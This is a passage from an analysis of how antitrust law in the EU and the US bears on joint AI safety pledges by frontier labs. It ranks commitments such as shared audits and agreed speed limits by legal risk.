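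Legal pressure therefore contributed to withdrawals in both countries before any court had issued a final ruling against an alliance. A pact on the pace of AI development would be easier to challenge than those alliances, because it would directly limit what competitors sell.

### What Europe allows

European Union law makes more room for some joint promises. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that competitors can usually agree on a sustainability standard if it meets six conditions:

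- Any interested competitor can take part in setting it.
- Nobody has to adopt it.
- Companies that adopt it can go beyond it.
- They share no more sensitive information than the standard requires.
- Companies outside the group can adopt it on fair terms.
- It doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else its members have no more than 20% of the market.

A shared way of testing AI models could meet these conditions. A speed limit agreed by the leading companies probably couldn't, because they have far more than 20% of the market and their products would improve more slowly. The companies could still seek an exemption by proving that the agreement was necessary and that their customers shared in the benefits. They could argue that customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. But the Commission wrote these guidelines with matters such as pollution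 and working conditions in mind, and it is uncertain whether they cover AI safety.

The EU's founding treaty also forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

### Which promises are safest

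The table ranks commitments by how exposed they are under American law.

| Commitment | How a court might see it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company tests longer, publishes more or admits evaluators | It has agreed with nobody | Very low |
| Several companies promise similar disclosure or outside checks | They may have agreed, but they can still sell what they like | Low |
| Companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models | Useful, unless they also reveal release plans | Low if they share only threats |
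| Companies let a shared auditor's findings pause all of them | One company's failure restricts another's output | High |
| Companies agree on a speed limit or release dates | They have limited output directly | Highest |

Embedded evaluators carry some risk when the same organisation works at two companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the evaluator passed one company's release plans to the other, a court could treat it as the go-between in a conspiracy, though redactions reduce that risk.

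Companies prefer parallel promises partly because of legal risk. Munich Re gave that risk as a reason for acting alone, and Amodei committed Anthropic alone to the one step that needed no agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration.

But AI companies have repeatedly signed joint pledges, including the White House accord, which they signed eleven days after the subscribers sued. Government involvement doesn't make a pledge immune from competition law. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had encouraged it. The AI companies' joint pledges on testing, safety frameworks, electricity and auditors were fairly safe legally because none limited how fast members could improve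 their models.

The law therefore seems to affect the terms of the joint commitments companies sign more than whether they sign them. Section 1 has always allowed companies to restrain themselves separately, so the law doesn't explain why they have been slow to do it. Fear of losing ground to rivals is a better explanation.
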